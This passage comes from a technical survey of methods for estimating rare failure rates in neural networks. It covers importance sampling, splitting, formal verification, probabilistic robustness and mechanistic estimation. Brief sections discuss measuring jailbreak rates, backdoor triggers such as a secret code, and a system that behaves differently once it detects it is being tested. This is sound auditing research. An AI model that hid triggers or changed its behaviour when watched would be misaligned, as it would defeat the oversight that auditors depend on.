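Splitting by small steps is awkward for text because a prompt cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount. Wu and Hilton compared four other methods on language models with one, two and four layers. They drew random prompts from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and lists of Spanish words. Each method estimated the probability that the model would give a chosen token the highest score as the next token. Each could run the model about 65,000 times per estimate, so direct sampling would usually have found no examples.

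Two of the methods use importance sampling, and both calculate gradients to find which prompt tokens would raise the target token's score. The independent-token method samples those tokens more often, treating each position separately. The random-walk method changes one token at a time and takes the rest of the prompt into account, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

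The other two methods use *activation extrapolation*. They record the model's activations or scores on ordinary prompts, fit a distribution to them and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target, so they don't need to find a prompt that produces it. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

The more elaborate version splits each recorded activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns about 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the target. Suppose the target appears only when both parts take an unusual value, and each does so once in 10,000 prompts. The sample then contains six or seven unusual values of each part, probably never together. Recombining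 them gives about 43 artificial activations that would produce the target out of 4.3 billion, for an estimated probability of 10⁻⁸. This estimate is correct if the two parts are independent, but too low if they tend to be unusual together.

The table shows the typical factor by which the estimates differed from the true values, calculated from the average squared logarithmic errors that Wu and Hilton report. The first row uses the best single guess for all tokens, and direct sampling can do no better here.

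| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Activation extrapolation, bell curve | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Activation extrapolation, recombined parts | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling was more accurate for every model size. The random-walk version did better on the largest model, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. Even the best method was typically wrong by a factor of four or more, and these figures overstate the accuracy of all the methods. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. An auditor who doesn't know those probabilities can't make this adjustment.

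Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a failing input. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy by treating the output as random. Their own version is still far from this ideal. Its accuracy stopped improving as they added many more samples, which suggests that the independence assumption was limiting it.

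### Two later splitting methods

Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to language models by working with activations, which can be changed in small steps. Their method ranks samples by the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. They tested it on the same models, prompt distributions and range of probabilities as Wu and Hilton. It had lower squared logarithmic error than recombining parts for all three model sizes. Recombining did better under measures that penalize underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no prompt that produced them.

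Applying splitting to activations requires a new assumption, because the method uses the probability of each activation, and the distribution of activations that real prompts produce has no known formula. Parulekar and Liu therefore fit a distribution to a sample. They chose one with heavier tails than a bell curve, which typically gave about five times the loss in their tuning experiments. The fitted distribution also treats the coordinates of the activation as independent, after a transformation that makes them uncorrelated. Some estimates were still far too low, especially for hexadecimal prompts, and Parulekar and Liu traced these errors to the tails of the fitted distribution. More steps per copy would not have helped, because the method was accurately estimating the probability under the wrong distribution.

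Another difficulty is supplying the score. No obvious number measures how close a conversation is to a *jailbreak*, in which a user gets a model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns the score from labelled examples. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close that list is to the lists for known failures. A failure unlike any of the labelled ones may therefore receive a low score.

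Wang and colleagues first tested SCARCE on small changes to MNIST digits, taking the failure rate among a million direct samples per image as the true probability. The average was 0.403%. The best versions of SCARCE gave estimates between 0.402% and 0.403%, while an existing splitting method gave 0.96%. However, failures this common don't require a special method, because direct sampling could estimate a probability of 0.4% to within 10% using about 25,000 tests.

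Wang and colleagues' second test concerned jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. An automated attacker succeeded in 5% to 25% of its attempts, depending on how many turns the conversation had lasted. To represent a service where attackers are rare, the researchers multiplied these rates by an assumed share of attackers, down to one in 1,000. SCARCE's estimates differed from the resulting figures by 2.6% on average, but those figures were themselves uncertain by about 28% either way, so the test could not show that SCARCE is accurate to within a few per cent. The jailbreaks were also rare only because of the multiplication. When the attacker used a different style of attack, the error rose to about 42% until the researchers recalibrated SCARCE on labelled examples of the new style.

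SCARCE has a mathematical guarantee against large overestimates. If no level's estimate is too high on average, there is at most a 5% chance that the overall estimate is 20 or more times the true value. It has no comparable guarantee against underestimates, which are more dangerous in a safety audit.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

The methods so far estimate how often random inputs cause a failure. A language model that samples its answers can also fail rarely on one fixed prompt, and several papers from 2026 estimate that probability. They all use a related model, or variant, that fails more often on the same prompt.

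Importance sampling is convenient here because testers can get token probabilities from both models and calculate the weights exactly. An answer's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant. But small differences in token probabilities multiply over a long answer. If the variant gives each of 50 tokens a probability 10% lower than the original does, the answer's weight is about 190, and a few such answers can dominate the estimate.

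Four approaches deal with this in different ways:

- Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, adjust a model's activations to obtain a less safe variant, sample answers from it and reweight them.
- Pernice and Aranguri measure the failure rate of several variants that lie along a line between a model and a less safe version of it. They fit a straight line to the logarithms of the rates and extend it to the model of interest.
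- Iterative unalignment, the method of Yang and colleagues, trains a variant specifically to serve as the proposal. The training rewards it for approaching the failure and penalises it for departing too far from the original model.
- Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, also extend a straight line, but need labelled answers from only one variant.

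ALE can work with one variant because the token probabilities show how much more or less likely each sampled failure would be under a slightly different variant. Averaging these changes over the failures gives the slope of the line. Suppose a variant 4.5 units from the original model fails on 12% of its answers, and the natural logarithm of the failure rate rises by 2 per unit of distance. The estimate for the original model is then 0.12 × e⁻⁹, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. A 10% error in the slope would make this estimate wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

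The table compares the four methods. The figures for the first come from Yang and colleagues, and those for the second come from an example in which Reichherzer and colleagues used the same kind of line.

| Method | Probabilities tested | Saving over direct sampling | How researchers checked it | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling from a less safe variant | Around 10⁻⁴ | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | Direct sampling | The variant produces every important kind of failure |
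| Line through several variants | Below about 1 in 2,000 | About 87 times fewer samples | Direct counts for two models, matched within a factor of about 2.5 | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line |
| Iterative unalignment | Down to 10⁻⁹ | Over 800 times less computing below 10⁻⁷, including training | Separate calculation for over 300 simple events | The training signal favours every important kind of failure |
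| ALE | About 3 in 100 down to a few in 100,000 | About 1,000 labelled answers instead of up to hundreds of thousands | Direct counts for 41 cases, 37 matched within a factor of three | The slope stays the same between the variant and the model |

The savings are not directly comparable because the papers count different resources. ALE, for example, also needs a larger number of unlabelled answers to decide which variant to use. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it on one open model, Qwen3-8B, using short pieces of code and counting a security flaw as a failure.

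Yang and colleagues could check probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ because most of their events were very simple, such as a particular word fragment appearing anywhere in the answer. At every step, the model assigns a probability to the fragment coming next. Adding these probabilities until the fragment first appears, then averaging the totals over ordinary answers, gives an accurate estimate even if none of those answers contains the fragment. No such shortcut exists for an event like "the agent deletes important data". For events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, 128 samples from the trained GPT-2 variants gave estimates within a factor of about 16 of the truth 95% of the time.

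The training signal need not match the failure exactly. To estimate how often an agent deletes important data, testers could reward the variant for issuing any deletion command. Harmless deletions would waste some samples, but they receive no weight in the final estimate. A signal that omits one way of losing data is much worse, because the variant may then almost never lose data that way. Yang and colleagues also tried a method that explores answers by making local changes to them, somewhat like the moves in splitting. It found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, and they suggest that it could not reach isolated groups of failing answers.

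### A missed region in real code

Reichherzer and colleagues measured the missed-region problem. For 12 of their cases, in which the model wrote whole functions, they collected failures by direct sampling and calculated coverage, the share of these failing programs that had also appeared among the variant's failures. The table shows three of the cases, with each estimate as a multiple of the directly measured rate, so 1 is correct.

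| Directly measured rate | Coverage | Importance sampling from the variant | ALE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 12% | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| 7.2 × 10⁻³ | 100% | 0.94 | 1.21 |

In the first case, the variant failed often, but none of its failing programs matched those of the original model. The importance-sampling estimate was about 77 times too low. Its 95% interval looked precise but ran from only 0.008 to 0.02 times the measured rate. In another case with no coverage, the estimate was 11 times too high because a single rare failure received a very large weight.

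ALE did better in the first case because it needs only the slope of the failure rate, which can be estimated from the variant's failures even if the original model fails in other ways. That slope isn't guaranteed to be right, and in the second case ALE's estimate was about eight times too low. Where coverage was nearly complete, importance sampling was usually more accurate than ALE.

An auditor can't calculate coverage in advance, since that requires the failures she is trying to avoid collecting. But she can compare the two estimates, because ALE produces both from the same answers. In the first case they differ by a factor of 100, which is good evidence of a problem. In the second they differ by only a factor of three even though both are much too low, so agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

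### Beyond the range of direct checks

These methods have been accurate, to varying degrees, where researchers could check the results by other means, but an auditor wants to use them where nobody can. SCARCE's best-controlled test was at a probability of 0.4%, and ALE's cases went down to a few in 100,000. Even the 4.3 billion prompts that Wu and Hilton ran would produce a token with probability 10⁻⁹ only about four times, so the "true" value there is uncertain by about half. Below these ranges, the auditor has to assume that the score, the fitted distribution, the straight line or the variant works as well as it did for more common failures.

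An evaluator can partly test whether an estimate has missed a region of failures by repeating it from different starting points or with a method that relies on a different assumption. She can also use the original method on a more common failure of the same system and compare the result with direct sampling. Agreement would show that the method can work on that system, but the rarer failure may have a different cause and lie in a different part of the input space.

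Direct tests remain useful for this reason, even when they find no failures. Suppose splitting gives an estimate of 10⁻⁸, and the system has also passed 100,000 independent tests drawn from D. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵, which holds wherever the failures are. The splitting estimate is 3,000 times lower, so to rely on it, the auditor needs a reason to believe that splitting did not miss a failure region with a probability between those two figures.

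## Guarantees over whole regions and estimates from the weights

Importance sampling and splitting can both miss a failure region that none of their samples reaches. Researchers can use two methods to draw conclusions about inputs nobody has run from the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Formal verification proves that the network behaves correctly on every input in a region. Mechanistic estimation calculates how often the network shows a given behavior, without running it on sampled inputs.

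### Worst-case robustness

Verification usually starts from one input x, such as a photograph, and a radius ε. The network is robust at x in the worst case if it gives the same answer for every input within ε of x:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where f(x) is the network's answer. Researchers call this set of inputs a ball, although under the most common measure of distance, the largest change in any single value, it is a box. If the radius is one brightness level, each of the obstacle detector's 150,528 values can go up or down by one level. The box then contains about 10^71,800 digital images, far too many to test one by one, yet they make up only about 10^−290,700 of all possible images.

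The definition requires only that the answer stays the same. A detector that reports "clear" for a photograph of a pedestrian, and for every image in the ball around it, is robust there but wrong. A proof of robustness is therefore useful only if someone knows the right answer for the starting image.

### Interval bounds by hand

A verifier can prove robustness by calculating how far each number inside the network can move. Consider a toy network that receives two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, and has two hidden neurons:

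h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's output is m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5, and the network meets its specification whenever m is positive. Suppose the sensors read 3 and 2, and each reading may be off by up to 1. Then x₁ is between 2 and 4, and x₂ is between 1 and 3.

*Interval bounds* follow these ranges through the network:

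1. The sum x₁ + x₂ is between 3 and 7, so h₁ is too.
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 3, so h₂ is between 0 and 3.
3. The output is at least 3 − 3 − 0.5 = −0.5 and at most 7 − 0 − 0.5 = 6.5.

The lower bound is negative, so this calculation does not prove that the network is safe. The network may still be safe, because the bound is too pessimistic. The calculation assumes that h₁ and h₂ can both equal 3 at once, but h₁ equals 3 only when x₁ is 2, and h₂ equals 3 only when x₁ is 4.

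Splitting the region reduces this error. The table shows what happens when the verifier cuts the range of x₁ in half.

| Range of x₁ | h₁ | h₂ | m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 | 3 to 7 | 0 to 3 | −0.5 to 6.5 |
| 2 to 3 | 3 to 6 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 5.5 |
| 3 to 4 | 4 to 7 | 0 to 3 | 0.5 to 6.5 |

The output is positive in both halves, which proves that the network is safe throughout the original box. If the verifier cuts the range of x₁ into pieces of width w, the lower bound is 1.5 − w, so it approaches the true minimum of 1.5 as the pieces shrink. The choice of cut matters, because halving the range of x₂ instead would leave one half with a lower bound of −0.5.

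Cutting up the input region is practical with two inputs, but cutting each of the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph once would produce about 10^925 pieces. Verifiers of larger networks therefore often split on whether a neuron is on or off. In the toy network, if x₁ − x₂ is positive, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and m = 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 1.5. Otherwise, h₂ = 0 and m is at least 2.5. Two cases are enough to find the exact minimum here, but each further neuron that could be on or off can double the number of cases, and 50 such neurons can produce about 10¹⁵.

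Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. The leading verifiers express each bound as a linear function of the inputs, so the bounds account for how neurons depend on the same readings. In the toy network, h₂ is never more than 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 1), a straight line that meets the ReLU curve at both ends of the range. Substituting this bound for h₂ gives m ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 1.25. The right-hand side is at least 1 everywhere in the box, which proves safety without splitting.

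The proof holds for every pair of real numbers in the box, including isolated points that have probability zero. It also holds under any input distribution confined to the box. Unlike a grid of tests, it does not need a separately supplied Lipschitz constant.

### Networks that verifiers can handle

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in an international competition, VNN-COMP. Each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit. It earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing if it runs out of time, but loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

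α,β-CROWN came first among seven ranked tools in the 2025 neural network verification competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It combines linear bounds with splitting, and runs much of the calculation on graphics processors. It came first again in 2026, among 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second that year.

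The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The table shows a selection.

| Task | Parameters | Input values that can vary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping a simulated drone stable | 275 | 6 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 photographs with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifying CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
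| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 138 million | Up to 150,528 |

These are the problems the organisers set, and a tool may run out of time on any of them. The ImageNet network has the same number of input values as the obstacle detector, but some of its 18 problems allow only one pixel to change. The transformers, the same family of networks as language models, have only two or three layers because larger ones are so hard to verify. They classify about 60% of photographs correctly, and their problems allow each brightness value to change by at most 1/255 of its range. The largest network in the table is tiny compared with a leading language model.

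A proof about real numbers may also not hold for the network as it runs on a computer, because computers round their results. After VNN-COMP 2025, the organisers told participants that some counterexamples caused a violation on one machine but not on another. For 2026 they fixed the software used to check counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on numerical details. An auditor should therefore be wary of a proof whose margin is close to the size of the rounding errors, unless the verifier accounts for rounding.

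### Certified robustness and the training seed

A network's *certified robustness* is the share of test inputs around which a verifier can prove that the network's answer does not change. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) found that it can depend heavily on the random seed, which controls the random choices made during training. They trained ten small networks on MNIST digits, changing only the seed, and ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, allowing five minutes per image.

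The networks had almost identical accuracy, averaging 99.5% with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but their certified robustness at a radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a second task, detecting frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for certified robustness. By comparison, the largest improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness were between 2 and 10 points, and none of those papers gave confidence intervals.

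The spread is large partly because of the choice of radius. Average certified robustness on MNIST fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a network that tolerates slightly larger changes than another can score far higher at a radius in between. An image also counts as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time, so a low score doesn't prove that a network is fragile. Ten seeds on one small architecture are too few to show how large the spread is in other settings.

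A developer might respond by choosing the seed with the best score. Le and Cao tested this by comparing each network's results on the first 50 images with its results on the other 50. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on the Mars images, so the best seed on one set of images may be unremarkable on another. Each proof remains valid for its network, but an auditor cannot assume that a retrained copy would have the same guarantees, even if its accuracy is the same.

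### Regions and properties beyond the reach of proof

A robustness proof covers only the ball of inputs around one photograph, so proofs for 10,000 daytime frames establish nothing about a frame taken in snow, which lies far outside all 10,000 balls. Wider guarantees are easier for networks with a few physical inputs. Five numbers describe the collision-avoidance network's situation, so a property of that network can cover a whole range of distances, angles and speeds.

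The verifier also needs a property written as a formula, such as "the output stays the same when no brightness value changes by more than 1/255." Nobody has a formula for which images show a person in the lane, so the verifier can't check the property "the output is 'obstacle' whenever a person is in the lane."

One workaround is to place an image generator in front of the network. A set of problems in the 2026 competition uses a generator that takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier tries to prove that the estimate is close to the distance given to the generator. This reduces the input from thousands of pixels to five numbers and defines the region in terms an engineer can recognise. However, the proof covers only images the generator can produce,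 so it doesn't cover snow if the generator never produces it.

### Probabilistic robustness

Many users could accept a network that fails on a sufficiently small share of disturbed inputs. *Probabilistic robustness* measures the share it handles correctly. For an input x with correct answer y, it is

PR(x) = P(f(x + δ) = y),

where δ is a random disturbance from a stated distribution, usually confined to a ball. A specification might require PR(x) to be at least 0.9999.

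For example, suppose each of the 3,072 brightness values in a photograph shifts up or down at random by up to ε. Network A fails only when the first 20 values all shift up, which covers 2⁻²⁰ of the ball, or about one part in a million. Network B fails on 30% of the ball. Both fail the worst-case test because each has at least one failing input. But network A's probabilistic robustness is about 0.999999 and network B's is 0.7, so only network A meets the specification.

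Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that worst-case robustness around chosen inputs is too strong a requirement, because it rejects a network for failing on an input that will practically never occur, and also too weak, because it guarantees nothing around other inputs. Their alternative applies to the whole input distribution D. If two inputs drawn from D are within δ of each other, the network's outputs should differ by no more than k times the distance between the inputs, with probability at least 1 − ε. Here ε is the permitted failure rate, not a radius.

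The 2019 paper also proposes a way to check this that combines proof with sampling. A verifier first computes a region that is certain to contain every violation but may also contain many harmless inputs. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of a violation inside that region. The method would not miss violations outside the region, because the proof rules them out there, but it could still miss a small pocket of them inside. The paper does not test the algorithm.

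### Training for either standard

Developers can train networks for either standard. *Adversarial training* searches for the most damaging small change to each training image and trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. Other methods train on randomly changed images to reduce the overall share of changes that cause errors.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 networks, seven image datasets and ten architectures. In most cases, adversarial training improved both worst-case and probabilistic robustness, and it often achieved higher probabilistic robustness than methods designed for that purpose. Methods aimed at probabilistic robustness gave weaker protection against the worst case, but they had higher accuracy on unaltered images and a smaller gap between performance on training images and on new ones. The benchmark measured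 worst-case robustness with four standard attacks, so these scores do not prove robustness in the worst case.

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (September 2026), Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir try to combine the two by searching for damaging changes but giving less weight to the most extreme ones. They report consistent gains in probabilistic robustness. They justify the method with a lower bound based on the training loss, −ln q, where q is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. When the network answers wrongly, q is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average loss over all disturbances is 0.0069, at most about 1% of them can cause a wrong answer.

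For the bound to guarantee a failure probability below 10⁻⁶, the average loss would have to be below about 7 × 10⁻⁷. A developer would normally estimate that average by sampling, and the sample could miss such rare failures entirely.

### Unknown disturbances

Testers rarely know the true distribution of disturbances, and many assume uniform or Gaussian noise for convenience. Network A does very well under uniform noise, but it would fail every time if a faulty sensor always brightened the top left corner of the image, where the first 20 values are.

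Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, replace the single distribution with a set of permitted distributions and take the lowest robustness under any of them. They prove that the result lies between worst-case robustness and ordinary probabilistic robustness. If the set contains every distribution on the ball, the result equals the worst case, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on a failing input. Anyone using this measure therefore has to justify the choice of set, which determines how strict the standard is.

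One method estimates the lowest robustness across the permitted noise distributions. It trains a small network to produce disturbances from a mixture of bell curves and adjusts the mixture to cause as many errors as possible. On three photograph datasets, this gave lower robustness than the usual noise distributions. The estimate is more cautious, but it is not a guaranteed minimum, because the search may miss the worst permitted distribution and a mixture with a limited number of bell curves may be unable to represent it.

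The choice between the standards depends on what produces the disturbances. If they come from sensor noise that engineers have measured, probabilistic robustness is more useful, because it distinguishes network A from network B and testers can estimate it for networks that are too large to verify. If someone can choose the disturbance, or nobody knows how disturbances arise, a low failure rate under random noise gives little assurance, and a proof is much more useful. Many networks, though, have a failing input, so no such proof is possible for them.

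### Three one-in-a-million conditions

Mechanistic estimation aims at the failure probability itself. An example in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows why knowledge of a network's structure could make this much easier. Suppose a catastrophe occurs only if three conditions all hold, each with probability 10⁻⁶, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

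10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find one catastrophe. When the conditions are sampled separately, seeing each one once takes about a million inputs. Estimating each condition's probability to within 10% takes about 100 million inputs, and the product of the estimates is then accurate to within about 17%.

Like activation extrapolation with recombined parts, this estimate relies on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be a trillion times higher than the estimate. Sampling each condition separately cannot show whether they occur together, so the evidence for independence has to come from the network's structure.

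The Alignment Research Center expects the explanation of this structure to be a formal description that an algorithm uses to calculate the estimate. The description might be as long as the network itself, and a person need not be able to understand it.

### The matching sampling principle

The centre's research rests on a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. Roughly, the conjecture is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output as accurately as sampling does in the same time. If the algorithm has as much time as N runs of the network take, its squared error should be at most the variance of the output divided by N. The average output is a failure probability when the output is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

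The algorithm must also be mechanistic, which the centre does not define formally. Roughly, it has to deduce the answer from the network's structure instead of assuming that tested inputs represent the rest. Suppose an algorithm starts from an explanation that predicts an average output of zero, then tries 100 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm would estimate it as 100/2¹⁰⁰, which is almost zero, because it has found no reason for the other inputs to behave the same way.

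The principle is limited to matching sampling because some facts about a network have no explanation. For example, a network's output might depend on 10 of its 100 input bits, and happen to be 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those bits. An explanation can identify the 10 bits, but the algorithm still has to check the combinations. The centre expects an algorithm that can match sampling on every network to outperform sampling by a wide margin on trained networks, which have more structure.

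This version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The full version therefore adds a second input, called the context, and requires the algorithm to be accurate on average over randomly chosen contexts. One short explanation cannot list the answers for all of them. Another version requires that developers can build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. Without such a requirement, a suitable explanation might exist but be impossible to find.

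### Carrying distributions through the layers

The centre's main method so far, *cumulant propagation*, follows a distribution through the network, somewhat as interval bounds follow a range. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance or covariance, and the third describes skew, or how lopsided the distribution is.

Here is a simplified version with the two hidden neurons from the toy network. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are now independent standard Gaussians and the output is h₁ + h₂. Before the ReLU, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 2, and their covariance is zero. After the ReLU, each neuron has mean 0.56 and variance 0.68. The output therefore has mean 1.13 and variance 1.36.

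If we assume that the output follows a bell curve with this mean and variance, we estimate the probability that it exceeds 6 at about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The true probability is about 1.4 × 10⁻³, or 90 times higher, because the ReLU removes negative values and leaves a long tail on the positive side. A standard correction that uses the third cumulant raises the estimate to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is still only about a sixth of the true value.

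A network with many neurons has far too many cumulants to track them all. A layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 pairs and 17 million triples. The centre's algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs, uses them to estimate those of the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. It approximates the ReLU by a polynomial because the rules for combining cumulants apply to sums and products. With more computing power, it can include higher-order cumulants.

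### The result for wide random networks

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported that a refined version of this method can outperform sampling. An MLP is a neural network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The researchers tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, random weights and independent Gaussian inputs.

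Their best algorithms were more accurate than sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases, they reached the same average squared error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The theory predicts that, for a fixed number of layers, sampling takes about n times as long as the best algorithm to reach the same accuracy, where n is the width of the network.

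The advantage was even greater for rare outputs. The algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with a relative error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as N sampled inputs require. If N is a million, such an event has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and there is a 99% chance that a million samples would not include it.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, partly because the researchers had not optimised them for the hardware. The algorithms also become less efficient as networks get deeper, and nobody has yet matched sampling for random networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width.

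The method's most important limit is that it does not yet work on trained networks. With random weights, each layer stays close to a Gaussian, so the largest corrections come from low-order cumulants. Training can make particular high-order combinations important, and a method that leaves them out may miss the behaviour an auditor is looking for. The Alignment Research Center hopes to give the algorithm "advice" about which combinations to track and update it at each step of training. The Center compares the random-network result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step to be much harder. It had earlier reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the second layer of weights is trained.

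### The input distribution is fixed in advance

In August 2026 a critic objected that the programme's results all depend on an input distribution fixed before the estimate begins. Someone who plants a hidden behaviour may know more than the testers about the inputs the system will receive in use. For example, if the deployed sensors report four significant figures and the test equipment reports three, a behaviour that depends on the fourth would have probability zero in the tests. Or a network might misbehave when it receives a secret 60-bit code. Under uniformly random inputs, a perfect estimator would give the code's probability as about 10⁻¹⁸, even though anyone who knows the code can send it every time.

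The Alignment Research Center's broader plan partly addresses this because it does not use a fixed distribution. Developers would repeatedly adjust the inputs to make catastrophes more likely while training the model to avoid them. The centre says this process must be able to represent inputs that nobody can compute. For example, if a model behaved catastrophically when given the prime factors of a certain very large number, developers should be able to train that behaviour away without knowing the factors.

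It also points out that assuming uniformly random inputs is less restrictive than it seems, because a generative model can turn random numbers into realistic images. The estimator can then treat the generator and the classifier as a single network. This helps with ordinary inputs, but the estimate still depends on how often the generator produces the trigger. As with the generator used in verification, someone has to check this generator against the inputs the system will actually receive.

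The principle requires accuracy only on average over random contexts, so it does not guarantee accuracy for contexts that an opponent selects. The centre considers accuracy for every possible context "too much to ask for". A context could itself be a complicated program, and an explanation written before anyone chose that program could not describe its structure.

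## Inputs that are chosen rather than drawn

A failure probability can be used to predict how often a system will fail only if inputs arrive without regard to where it fails. Suppose a language model fails whenever a prompt meets a certain condition, and prompts drawn from the test distribution meet it with probability 10⁻¹². A service that receives a billion prompts a day would get such a prompt by chance about once every three years. If a hundred people learn about the condition and each send ten such prompts a day, the service gets a thousand a day, a million times the natural frequency.

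The formula p = P(x ∈ F) treats the input distribution D as independent of the failure region F. An attacker makes D depend on F by looking for inputs that cause failures. Reweighting old test results does not solve this, because the attacker will move to another part of F as soon as engineers repair the part under attack.

A condition that hardly ever occurs in tests can become common in use in three ways. A user can search for failures and repeat the ones they find. A builder can plant a trigger and send it later. Or the system can respond to signs of being tested. In that case nobody has to select an input, because the condition is the absence of those signs, which may almost never occur in a test but nearly always occurs in use.

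### An auditor against an opponent

In a simple game, an auditor picks tests and an opponent then picks inputs. There are ten kinds of request, any of which might contain a flaw. The auditor has time to test five of them thoroughly, and engineers repair whatever she finds. If she always tests the five most common kinds, an opponent who knows this attacks one of the other five and never runs into a repair. If she picks five at random, he hits an untested kind half the time, whatever he chooses. She can't do better than that without testing more kinds. How common each kind is in normal use doesn't affect this result.

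In practice, the evaluator cannot test even one kind of image or long prompt exhaustively, so some failures remain. An opponent who knew where F was would succeed every time, however small p was. The system is protected because he does not know this and has to spend effort finding out.

Let q be the chance that one attempt with his search method finds a failure, and let c be the cost of an attempt. He needs 1/q attempts on average to find a failure, so his expected cost is c/q. The table compares two made-up systems at 2 cents an attempt.

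| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural failure probability | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² |
| Failures a year at a billion ordinary inputs a day | 365,000 | 0.4 |
| Chance that one search attempt succeeds | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Expected cost of finding a failure | $2,000 | $1 |

System B is a million times safer for ordinary users but 2,000 times easier to break. The two measures can differ this much because a search uses information that random sampling ignores, such as the system's replies to earlier attempts. In the sphere task described earlier, 20 million random points revealed no errors, but a search found errors close to ordinary points.

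The auditor can put a lower bound on the opponent's cost by running his search method herself. If she makes n attempts without a failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that q, the chance of finding a failure per attempt, is below 3/n. His expected cost is then at least cn/3, where c is the cost per attempt. At $0.02 per attempt, she needs 1.5 million attempts without a failure to show that finding one costs at least $10,000 on average, and those attempts cost her $30,000 if she pays the same price as he does. This bound applies only to the method she tried. An opponent with a better method may pay far less, and once he has found a failure he can share it for free.

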